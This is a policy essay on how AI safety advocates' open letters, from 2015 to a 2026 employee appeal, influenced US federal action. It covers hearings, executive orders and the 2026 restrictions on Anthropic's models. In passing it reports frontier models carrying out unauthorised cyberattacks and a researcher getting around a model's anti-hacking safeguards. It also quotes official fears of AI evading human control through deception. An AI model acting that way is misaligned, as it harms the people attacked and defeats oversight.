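# Why AI Safety Advocates Had Little Influence on the US Federal Government, and What Changed the Odds for Open Letters

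## How Washington can act on an open letter, and how influence is measured

AI safety advocates are researchers, non-profit groups and campaigners who ask governments to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They have pressed the US federal government for about a decade, but little binding action has followed. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public appeal to Washington. The appeal renewed the questions of why there had been so little binding action and whether the odds of such action had changed.

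The advocates worry most about losing control of AI. Companies now use frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, to do more and more of the work of building the next ones. If this process, called recursive self-improvement, speeds up, people may lose the ability to understand or stop the resulting systems. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) gives a fair sample of the argument. Frontier models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP that oversight gets harder as the models get more powerful. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the race to build superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence, to Russian roulette. Some people leading AI development partly agree. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic,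 has put the chance of a really bad outcome at one in four.

They agree much less on the remedy. Purser's institute wants compulsory audits of frontier developers. A newer group, Irreplaceable, wants all frontier development to stop. ControlAI's *How to Help* proposes countering extinction risk by first designing policies that target superintelligence and then persuading policymakers to adopt them. So one group may count an outcome such as an audit law as a win, while another may see it as permission to continue frontier development.

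Here, an open letter means a public text in which named signers ask someone with power to do something, while a statement may only assert a view. A document's label doesn't reliably show which it is. *Pacing the Frontier* is headed "statement", but it is an open letter because its signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, which means deliberately controlling its speed, with slowing down as one option. The difference matters for measuring influence because officials can grant or refuse a request, but when a text only asserts a view, one can only look for signs that officials came to share it.

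### What the federal government can do

The easiest response to an open letter is a speech or a meeting, which any official can decide to give and which leaves nothing to undo. On 29 September 2026 President Trump received AI executives at the White House, and according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation. Congressional hearings are a stronger response of the same kind, because committees can put company staff under oath. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants Congress to use them to find out which models the companies are training and with how much computing power. Such soft powers can matter a good deal. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* points out that White House offices cannot create laws but can steer the agencies that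 hold formal authority.

The next option is a voluntary agreement, negotiated by the president's staff, which companies can choose to join and can stop complying with without breaking a law. President Biden's White House obtained the first such AI commitments in 2023, from seven companies. Some involved outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported for AP at the time that they didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The September 2026 White House accord, signed by six executives, has a similar gap. It commits their companies to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as not legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it establishes no common auditor or single testing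 method.

Federal agencies can also test models and publish guidance, mainly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 the administration announced that several leading developers had agreed, again voluntarily, to give CAISI access to their models before release, as the consultancy EY noted. Agency heads make these decisions, under secretaries whom the president appoints. How easily a successor can reverse them depends on their form, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress, as cited in FAS's *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS*. An agency can replace guidance quickly, but changing a formal rule usually requires new public notice and comment, so a finished rule is harder to reverse than an executive order. The ranking from weak to strong is only rough at this point.

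An executive order is a written directive from the president. According to the CRS report *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), an agency or White House official usually writes a draft, and the Office of Management and Budget circulates it to other agencies for comment, commonly through at least three drafts. Justice Department lawyers then check its legality, and the president decides whether to sign. The order has legal force only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress gives the president, and the president cannot use it to spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

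The weakness of an executive order is that a later president can revoke it without Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the standard example of notices telling federal contractors' employees that they need not join a union. The first President Bush required the notices in 1992, Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, the second President Bush restored it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009.

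An executive order does not necessarily bind companies. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies deadlines of 30 and 60 days for various tasks. For developers, it set up a voluntary framework under which they can let the government examine models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A clause states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

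The strongest instrument is a statute, a law that Congress passes and the president signs. No president can repeal one alone. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative has its own chapter in the US Code, which govinfo, the government's publishing site, dates to a law of 1 January 2021, and it has outlasted two changes of president. (Congress enacted it inside the annual defence bill, over Trump's veto.)

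That durability requires votes in Congress. A bill needs a majority in the House, which is 218 if all 435 members vote. In the 100-seat Senate it usually needs 60 votes, because a minority can otherwise block a final vote by prolonging debate, known as a filibuster. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can still enact it with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

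The Congress that sits from 3 January 2027 shows how far apart these thresholds are. Democrats have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), so they can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. To overcome a filibuster, they need four Republican senators to join them, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans, assuming no Democrat defects. Trump reminded reporters of his veto the morning after the election, according to Reuters' *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*.

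Wiblin suggests that one way around a presidential veto is to put AI provisions into bills that fund the government or the military, because those are hard for a president to veto. He doubts that rules strong enough to slow AI development currently have the votes for an override.

### Five levels of influence

The forms of action describe what government does. A separate scale is needed for how far an appeal got, and five results are worth keeping apart:

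1. **Access.** Officials meet the signers or take their calls.
2. **Agenda.** Officials spend time on the problem: a hearing, a bill, a working group.
3. **Wording.** The advocates' concern or proposal turns up in an official text. Center for AI Policy's *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (2025) complained of a failure here: in the 273-page report of a House task force on AI, the word "catastrophic" appeared once, in a footnote.
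4. **Binding act.** Someone acquires a legal duty. It matters who, since an order may bind agencies and leave companies free.
5. **Survival.** The act is still in force under the next administration.

Suppose that 400 researchers publish a letter asking Congress to make every frontier developer report serious safety incidents to CAISI within 72 hours. Within a week, three of the signers gain access by briefing Senate staff. In the spring, the letter reaches the agenda when a committee holds a hearing on incident reporting and a senator introduces a bill. The letter also succeeds on wording, because CAISI publishes guidance that repeats it almost verbatim, encouraging companies to report "serious safety incidents" within 72 hours. The bill then fails in the Senate with 57 of the 60 votes needed to end debate. The organisers can truthfully tell their donors about a briefing, a hearing and a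 federal document with their language in it, but a company that hides an incident still breaks no law.

In another version of this example, the bill fails, but the president then uses an existing statute to order companies to file the reports. The letter has now reached the fourth level. Fourteen months later, a new president takes office and revokes the order that afternoon, so the letter fails at the fifth level.

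Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI imposed a requirement on developers. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. PPC Land (2026) sees the voluntary review in Trump's June 2026 order as a close copy of that requirement. If that is right, Trump brought the idea back after 17 months without obliging developers to comply.

The levels need not come in order. For example, an official can use a phrase from a letter without meeting its signers. The scale measures how firmly the government has committed itself, rather than how much safer people are. A hearing that shames a company into improving its security could do more good than a statute that no agency enforces.

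### Whether the letter was the cause

Even when a letter's proposal becomes law, it can be hard to tell whether the letter helped. Suppose the 72-hour rule passes, but an AI system broke into a hospital network in the month after the letter, and Senate staff had been drafting a similar bill for a year. The letter may have contributed nothing, even though it came before the law. Anyone who credits a letter with Biden's 2023 order must likewise account for the voluntary commitments that 15 companies had already made, which the order built on according to the White House (2024).

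No one can rerun history without the letter. Three checks narrow the possibilities.

The first test is whether the letter came before work on the government's action began. The date the action was signed can be very misleading. Because orders usually go through the rounds of drafting that Richards describes, one signed a week after a letter was probably under way before the letter appeared, although presidents have sometimes skipped the procedure. Timing is more useful for ruling out a letter's influence than for proving it. For example, the June 2026 order cannot be an effect of a letter from July, and the July signers presented their request as "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". If the government only continues that work, the letter deserves little credit for it.

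Shared wording is the second check. A phrase such as "AI safety" is too common to prove anything, but a distinctive term or an unusual number, such as the 72 hours, can be traced to a source. Wording can also point to a source other than the letter. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the September 2026 accord, in which companies pledge to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That language is closer to the news reports of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems than to any request for pacing. Even a distinctive match is not conclusive, because an official and a letter-writer may both have borrowed from a third document.

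The last check is the reasons officials give for their decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that when Trump cancelled the planned May signing of an earlier version of his AI order, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". According to EY, White House officials and industry had objected to the draft's possible effect on innovation. The two accounts are consistent, which is some reason to believe them, but they do not show whether Trump already held the view or took it from the companies. Politicians also give the reasons they would like to be known for, so an official who thanks a letter's signers may be flattering them, and one who acted because of the letter may prefer not to admit it.

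There is a good case that a letter influenced a measure if work on the measure began after the letter, the text contains the letter's own unusual terms, and an official with nothing to gain names the letter as a reason. Any one of these alone is much weaker evidence. All three checks almost entirely miss the influence of a letter that persuades officials to drop a bad bill, because there may be no text to compare.

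### What the signers ask for

How well an open letter works, and how easily its influence can be measured, depends on what it requests. The letter asking for a 72-hour reporting deadline is easy to assess, because anyone could look up the law a year later and see whether companies have to report. But such a specific request is also harder to grant. Companies know exactly what it would require of them, and a researcher who would prefer a deadline of a week may decline to sign.

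*Pacing the Frontier*, by contrast, makes a broad request for government support for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools". A sympathetic speech at a summit, a small research grant or the opening of treaty talks with China might all count as support. That breadth probably helped a large group of people from competing companies agree on one text, and it lets an official say yes without committing to much. It also allows signers and sceptics to disagree in good faith about whether a particular federal action met the request.

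Congress already has more specific proposals before it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act among the pending bills. The act would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The signers would have had to agree on these clauses to endorse them by name, but anyone could then check which ones became law.

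## The documentary record: warnings and federal responses from 2015 to June 2026

AI safety advocates issued six main public appeals before July 2026, from a 2015 call for more research to an October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, organised four of them.

### Asking for research, 2015 to 2017

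The 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, called for more work on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, and came with a paper listing possible projects. The physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and several thousand others signed it. It addressed researchers more than governments, so it could have succeeded even if the federal government had ignored it.

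In 2016 the White House science office held public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and asked for written comments, receiving 161. In the resulting report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council's technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

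The committee was less dismissive than that passage suggests when read alone. It argued that the government should follow "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were correct. The government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, while "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". The 2015 letter had called for roughly this kind of research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

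The committee's reasoning works only if superintelligence is far away, and the report's evidence on that was mixed. In the covering letter, two of President Obama's advisers thought it very unlikely that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. But the report also cited a survey in which half the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. In fairness to the officials, the professional bodies had urged calm. Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote, in a public comment excerpted by MIRI, that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence. He still wanted the government to fund a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", so the request for research had support even from people who rejected the advocates' main reason for it.

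The letter's influence is clearest in a companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. A footnote on a page about fairness and accountability cites the open letter by its full title. Another footnote, attached to a call for more investment in AI safety and security, lists the research paper that accompanied the letter. A short passage on long-term safety raises the possibility of "recursive self-improvement" and calls for research on "value learning", in which a system infers what people want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed value learning as a research topic in his comment to the White House.

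The letter passes all three checks for influence. It came before the government's work began, the plan uses the advocates' vocabulary, and the plan's footnotes name the source. The letter therefore influenced the plan's wording, and no later appeal's influence is as well documented. Its request was also the easiest of the six to grant, because the plan set research priorities without appropriating any money.

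The Asilomar principles of 2017 had much less visible influence in Washington. The Future of Life Institute drew up the 23 principles at a conference in California, and thousands of people signed them, including Hawking, Musk and the heads of leading AI laboratories. The signers called for strict safety and control measures on AI systems that improve or copy themselves, and urged developers in a race to avoid cutting corners on safety. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but Congress did not, and no federal measure can be confidently traced to them.

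The research plan went through two revisions. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) went further than the 2016 text by naming "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". A comment from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2022), a small research group, is a more plausible source of the phrase than either of the two famous open letters of spring 2023. The institute urged changes to seven of the plan's eight strategies when officials asked for public comments in 2022. NITRD dates the update to 23 May 2023, only two months after the letter calling for a pause, and the statement on extinction risk appeared a week after the update. Officials may equally have built on the 2016 passage about self-modifying systems.

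### From a pause to a prohibition, 2023 to 2025

The next appeals followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and they asked for much more. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. No leading laboratory paused, and no federal agency ordered a pause.

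The letter also asked for new regulators, watermarks on AI output, public money for safety research, and the tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. These requests drew less attention, but federal policy later included several of them. The letter looks like a failure if judged only by its title, but these other requests make its record harder to assess.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Hundreds of scientists and executives signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement made no specific request that officials could refuse. That December Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, devoted one of his nine closed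 forums on AI to "doomsday scenarios", which put the subject on the agenda. It is hard to say how much the statement contributed to this, because many senators had been discussing AI since the spring.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2024, had only 13 signers, but eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prevented staff from criticising them over risks, and to create anonymous ways to report concerns to boards and regulators. One signer, William Saunders, testified at a Senate hearing in September 2024. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. The bill covers much the same ground as the letter, so the letter reached the federal agenda more visibly than some with thousands of signers.

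The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 went the furthest. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and Hinton, but also former advisers to President Trump (Steve Bannon) and President Obama (Susan Rice). The administration did not take up the request.

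| Appeal | Request | Signers | Federal response | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | More research on reliable, beneficial AI | Several thousand | The 2016 research plan cites the letter | Wording |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Follow 23 guidelines | Thousands | None traceable | None |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month pause; tracking of large models and computing power | Over 30,000 | No pause; hearings; a similar reporting duty in Biden's order | Agenda, or a binding act if the letter led to the duty |
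| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None, only a view | Hundreds, including three laboratory heads | Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" | Agenda |
| Right to warn, June 2024 | Let company staff report risks | 13 insiders | Senate hearing and a bill | Agenda |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Conditional prohibition | Over 100,000 | None traceable | None |

### Where the measures of 2023 came from

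In 2023 Congress held hearings on AI, companies made commitments to the White House, President Biden signed an executive order that included a reporting requirement, and the Commerce Department set up an institute to test models. If advocates had little influence, there must be another explanation for these measures.

ChatGPT is an obvious alternative explanation for the hearings. At the best-known one, on 16 May, Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had not signed the pause letter, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. The senators also asked about elections, copyright and jobs, none of which the advocates considered the main danger. In July, however, the same subcommittee heard from Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the letter, and from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The advocates clearly had access by then, and they were contributing to a discussion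 that ChatGPT had started.

The voluntary commitments of July 2023 contain some of the advocates' own language. Seven companies promised to test their models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities and for the capacity to "self-replicate", or make copies of themselves. Few people outside AI safety research worried about self-replication at the time. But the companies helped negotiate the text, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement seven weeks earlier. The phrase could have come from campaigners or from company researchers who had held the same worry for years, and in this small field they were often the same people.

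Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, imposed the only real duty on developers. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, companies had to tell the government about their safety tests and security measures for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would reach the model threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, but real clusters run well below their maximum and would take longer. No model then on the market was known to have exceeded the model threshold, so the duty applied mainly to the next generation of models.

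Two features of the reporting duty resemble what advocates had requested. The order's definition of a risky model covered three dangers, including "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", which is the advocates' central fear in almost their own words. The other two, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, were standard concerns of security officials. The duty to report clusters also matches the pause letter's request to track large pools of computing power. This match is not conclusive evidence of the letter's influence, because researchers had proposed such tracking earlier and the Commerce Department had used measures of computing performance in its chip export controls of October 2022.

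Most of the order had other origins. Safety and security was one of its eight policy headings, and the others included workers' rights, privacy and competition. The civil rights provisions continued the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* from 2022. The testing guidance built on a risk framework that Congress had asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop, in a law passed before ChatGPT existed.

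In London, two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department placed inside NIST. Its name used the advocates' term, but the immediate model may have been Britain's AI Safety Institute, announced six days earlier. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, considered such institutes the main success of the period. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argued that they built expertise and aroused much less opposition than attempts at binding regulation. He also warned that the order, and with it the American institute's power, was in danger.

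"Little influence" is too strong a description of 2023. Advocates had access and a place on the agenda, and their concerns appeared in official texts and in one binding order. It is uncertain how far their appeals caused that order, since the government was plainly going to do something about AI after ChatGPT. The most defensible claim is that their appeals affected which dangers the order named and what companies had to report.

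### The reversal, and the vote that interrupted it

The reporting duty lasted just under 15 months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a more durable formal rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not completed the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later Trump ordered officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to change or cancel whatever conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI.

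The next month Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone notes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that the summit was part of the same series as Britain's 2023 "AI Safety Summit." In June 2025 the Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from the name of the American AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

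Much of the institute's work continued after it was renamed CAISI. It still made voluntary agreements with developers and examined models for security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for such risks and called for investment in AI interpretability and control, two established fields of safety research. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) cites the same plan as the best example of the administration's pro-innovation stance. The plan was pro-innovation and also supported safety work. The administration rejected AI safety as a political cause and removed the duty on companies, but it kept people in government who could test a frontier model.

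The Senate then rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, a result that would be surprising if safety advocates had simply been defeated. In May 2025 the House had passed a ten-year moratorium as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's version would have put states at risk of losing federal broadband money if they enforced such laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

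AI safety groups had campaigned to remove the moratorium, but so had many state attorneys general, Republican governors, child-safety organisations and musicians who feared AI imitations of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove it, represents Tennessee, where country music is a major industry. The margin of the vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because a compromise between Blackburn and Senator Ted Cruz had just collapsed, and Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, then voted to remove it himself. Nothing in the public record shows that the safety groups were necessary to the result.

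The vote left states free to act, and in September 2025 California enacted a law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In December Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so this one created a Justice Department task force to sue states, threatened some of their federal funding and called for a federal bill to preempt, or override, state laws. The hosts of a Lawfare podcast discussed the order together with the split between Silicon Valley Republicans and populists in Trump's movement, a split that soon mattered for frontier models too.

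### Why the administration restricted new models in 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and withheld it from wide release. Federal policy changed within weeks. On 30 April, according to the law firm Jones Walker, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, describes a call in which Vance told Altman, Amodei and other executives that models like Mythos could let attackers cripple small banks, hospitals and water plants.

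By early May the press was reporting that the White House planned to vet frontier models before their release. In the podcast episode *An "FDA for AI" at the White House?*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed how Mythos had changed the administration's view of AI risk and why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to make vetting mandatory. Ball had been an AI adviser in Trump's White House.

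The administration responded with the voluntary order, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May but cancelled about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, telephoned him that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review would become licensing. It also quotes an unnamed source calling the draft "just something doomers wanted", a mocking name for people who fear AI catastrophe. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the same remark to Sacks, and adds that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also pressed Trump to drop the draft.

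The remark is poor evidence that advocates were behind the order, whoever made it, because calling a proposal a doomers' idea is also a way to discredit it. Days before the planned ceremony, a different group, Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement, had urged the president to take stronger action by requiring testing of advanced models. Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute this appeal to the movement's deep suspicion of Silicon Valley. Inside the government, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed.

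Trump signed a slightly weaker version of the order on 2 June. It cut the period in which developers could give the government early access to a model from 90 days to 30. Participation remained voluntary, so Bannon's group did not get the mandatory tests it wanted. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans".

The order's text in the Federal Register suggests that earlier safety appeals had little influence on it. It never uses the word "safety". It directs agencies to harden their computer systems against "external threats" and to prosecute people who use AI to break into computer systems. The National Security Agency is to use a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The order does not address models that escape their developers' control. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes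 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise gives cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and American leadership as the reasons for the order.

Advocates may still have had an indirect influence. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the planned order as largely an extension of the testing agreements that CAISI had already signed with developers. Those agreements depended on an institute that dated from 2023, when officials paid more attention to advocates' concerns. If that account is right, the earlier campaign helped create the testing capacity that the order would use, even though Mythos prompted the order.

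The administration turned to compulsion ten days after signing a voluntary order. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against use for hacking. On 12 June Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. Bloomberg called the order the most significant federal intervention in an AI company's operations to date.

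The immediate cause seems to have been a fault in the safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found a way around them and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor software flaws and that other public models could also find them.

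Reporters who saw Lutnick's letter disagree about whether it explained his decision. Bloomberg found no stated basis for the restrictions, only a reference to laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Reuters reported, in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that Lutnick warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models. Both may be describing the same passage, which Bloomberg took as standard legal language and Reuters took as a reason for the restrictions.

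Concern about hacking is a better general explanation than politics because it also accounts for what happened to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found capabilities similar to Fable 5's. Politics may still have affected how harshly the government acted against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. A hostile administration may have been more willing to believe the worst about Fable 5.

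None of this resulted from a request by AI safety advocates to restrict these particular models. In the only open letter known to have addressed the Anthropic restrictions, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick on 14 June to lift them. On 26 June he let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June his department lifted the remaining controls on both models.

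The cybersecurity experts' letter may have helped, but the only evidence that it did is the timing: its request was granted in 16 days. Anthropic's staff had been meeting officials almost every day since the order, and Lutnick gave other reasons for his decision. According to Rinehart, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for future releases, and to report malicious activity. A negotiated settlement is enough to explain the result without the letter.

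Lutnick wrote of the settlement that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order whose section on frontier models expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. The government had now used a different law to require a licence for a model, and had then approved the model. Rinehart, a critic of the change, calls this "an ad hoc licensing regime".

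He also quotes an acquaintance in national security who told him, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." That overlooks the events of 2023, but it fits the timing of this administration's actions fairly well. The restrictions began after Mythos appeared, tightened after someone found a hole in its safeguards, and concerned hacking throughout. The government was therefore already willing to impose restrictions on AI companies weeks before the employees' letter of July 2026.

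### Private persuasion and what would have happened anyway

Several turning points were conversations that the public knows about only because someone disclosed them. Sacks left no memo when he persuaded Trump to cancel the May signing. Jassy's warning about Fable 5 appears in press reports but not in any published government finding. Advocates have had such conversations too. Obama told *Wired* in 2016 that he and others had spoken to people like Musk who worried about superintelligent machines. In the same interview, he saw some prudence in watching for signs of general intelligence. No record shows whether Musk changed Obama's mind or told him something his advisers already believed.

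Influence can also come from unexpected sources that researchers would not find by comparing Biden's executive order with open letters. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told AP in 2023 that the president had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI is the villain.

The documents also don't show what officials would have done without the appeals. In 2016 the White House committee believed that the right policies were almost the same whether or not superintelligence was a danger, so even a policy that advocates wanted might not have resulted from their appeals. Leicht suspected in 2024 that growing harm from AI would have drawn attention to the problem without the campaigns. It is just as hard to rule out that the appeals mattered. If nobody had pressed for a testing institute in 2023, the Commerce Department might have had no specialists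 to meet Anthropic's engineers about Fable 5. It might then have kept the model off the market for longer, or never restricted it.

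## What advocates and their critics say went wrong

Private persuasion leaves few documents, so the best evidence about it comes from the people who did it. They know what congressional staff asked them and which arguments ended a meeting. But they also have reasons to slant their accounts. A director appealing for donations needs his group's record to look good, and an analyst who favoured another strategy may be too quick to call the chosen one a failure. Their accounts are most credible where they admit something that hurts their own case or where a rival's evidence supports them.

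### The Center for AI Policy

The most detailed account concerns the Center for AI Policy, a small group that began lobbying Congress in June 2023 and closed in 2025. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published a fundraising appeal that described what the group had done.

Its main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, first published in April 2024. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to pay for private audits. A small federal office would check the audits and could block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate. The bill also addressed liability for catastrophic harm, required reports from wholesalers who sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter, and created emergency powers to act against a system that was escaping human control. A second edition, in April 2025, relied more on private auditors and less on officials, to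 try to attract Republicans.

The centre did not ask for a pause. Green-Lowe wrote that when advocates raised a ban with congressional staff, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, but when they proposed mandatory audits, staff invited them back. He wanted the government to be able to order a pause later, but it had no list of the country's data centres, and he thought it would need at least several months to hire specialists and agree on standards before it could tell any company to stop.

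Two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Besides half-hour meetings, the centre held panels on subjects staff already followed, such as AI and music, and brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks. Green-Lowe counted 406 congressional meetings in just under two years. He wrote that the centre met most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter, but 406 meetings is only a little over 50 a quarter, so he must have meant staff in a core of important offices.

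His strongest claim is that three congressional offices accepted the centre's edits to their draft bills, for instance by giving a safety office more power. He would not name the offices because doing so would break Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check the claim. Other results are public but smaller. The centre was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million proposal to help sellers of synthetic DNA check who their customers are. Three sponsors of other bills quoted the centre in press releases. None of the bills it had edited passed. Green-Lowe blamed an exceptionally unproductive Congress. That is fair, but it also means nobody found out whether the bills had enough votes to pass. On the five-level scale, the centre had access and some influence on the wording of drafts.

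By May 2025 it had about $150,000 left and needed at least $1.6 million a year. Green-Lowe had unsuccessfully asked eight funders for help, including Open Philanthropy, the foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He concluded that the movement was funding research and giving far too little to direct advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate.

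Most of what is known about the funders' reasons comes from Green-Lowe, whom they had just turned down. Some told him they had more promising options. Others said that politics no longer looked like an effective route to AI safety, or that third parties had advised against supporting the centre. Funders also worry that clumsy lobbying can turn an issue partisan or lock in a bad law, whereas failed research usually just wastes money. Some people who know the funding side have since put more of the blame on the centre, mainly for hiring too quickly.

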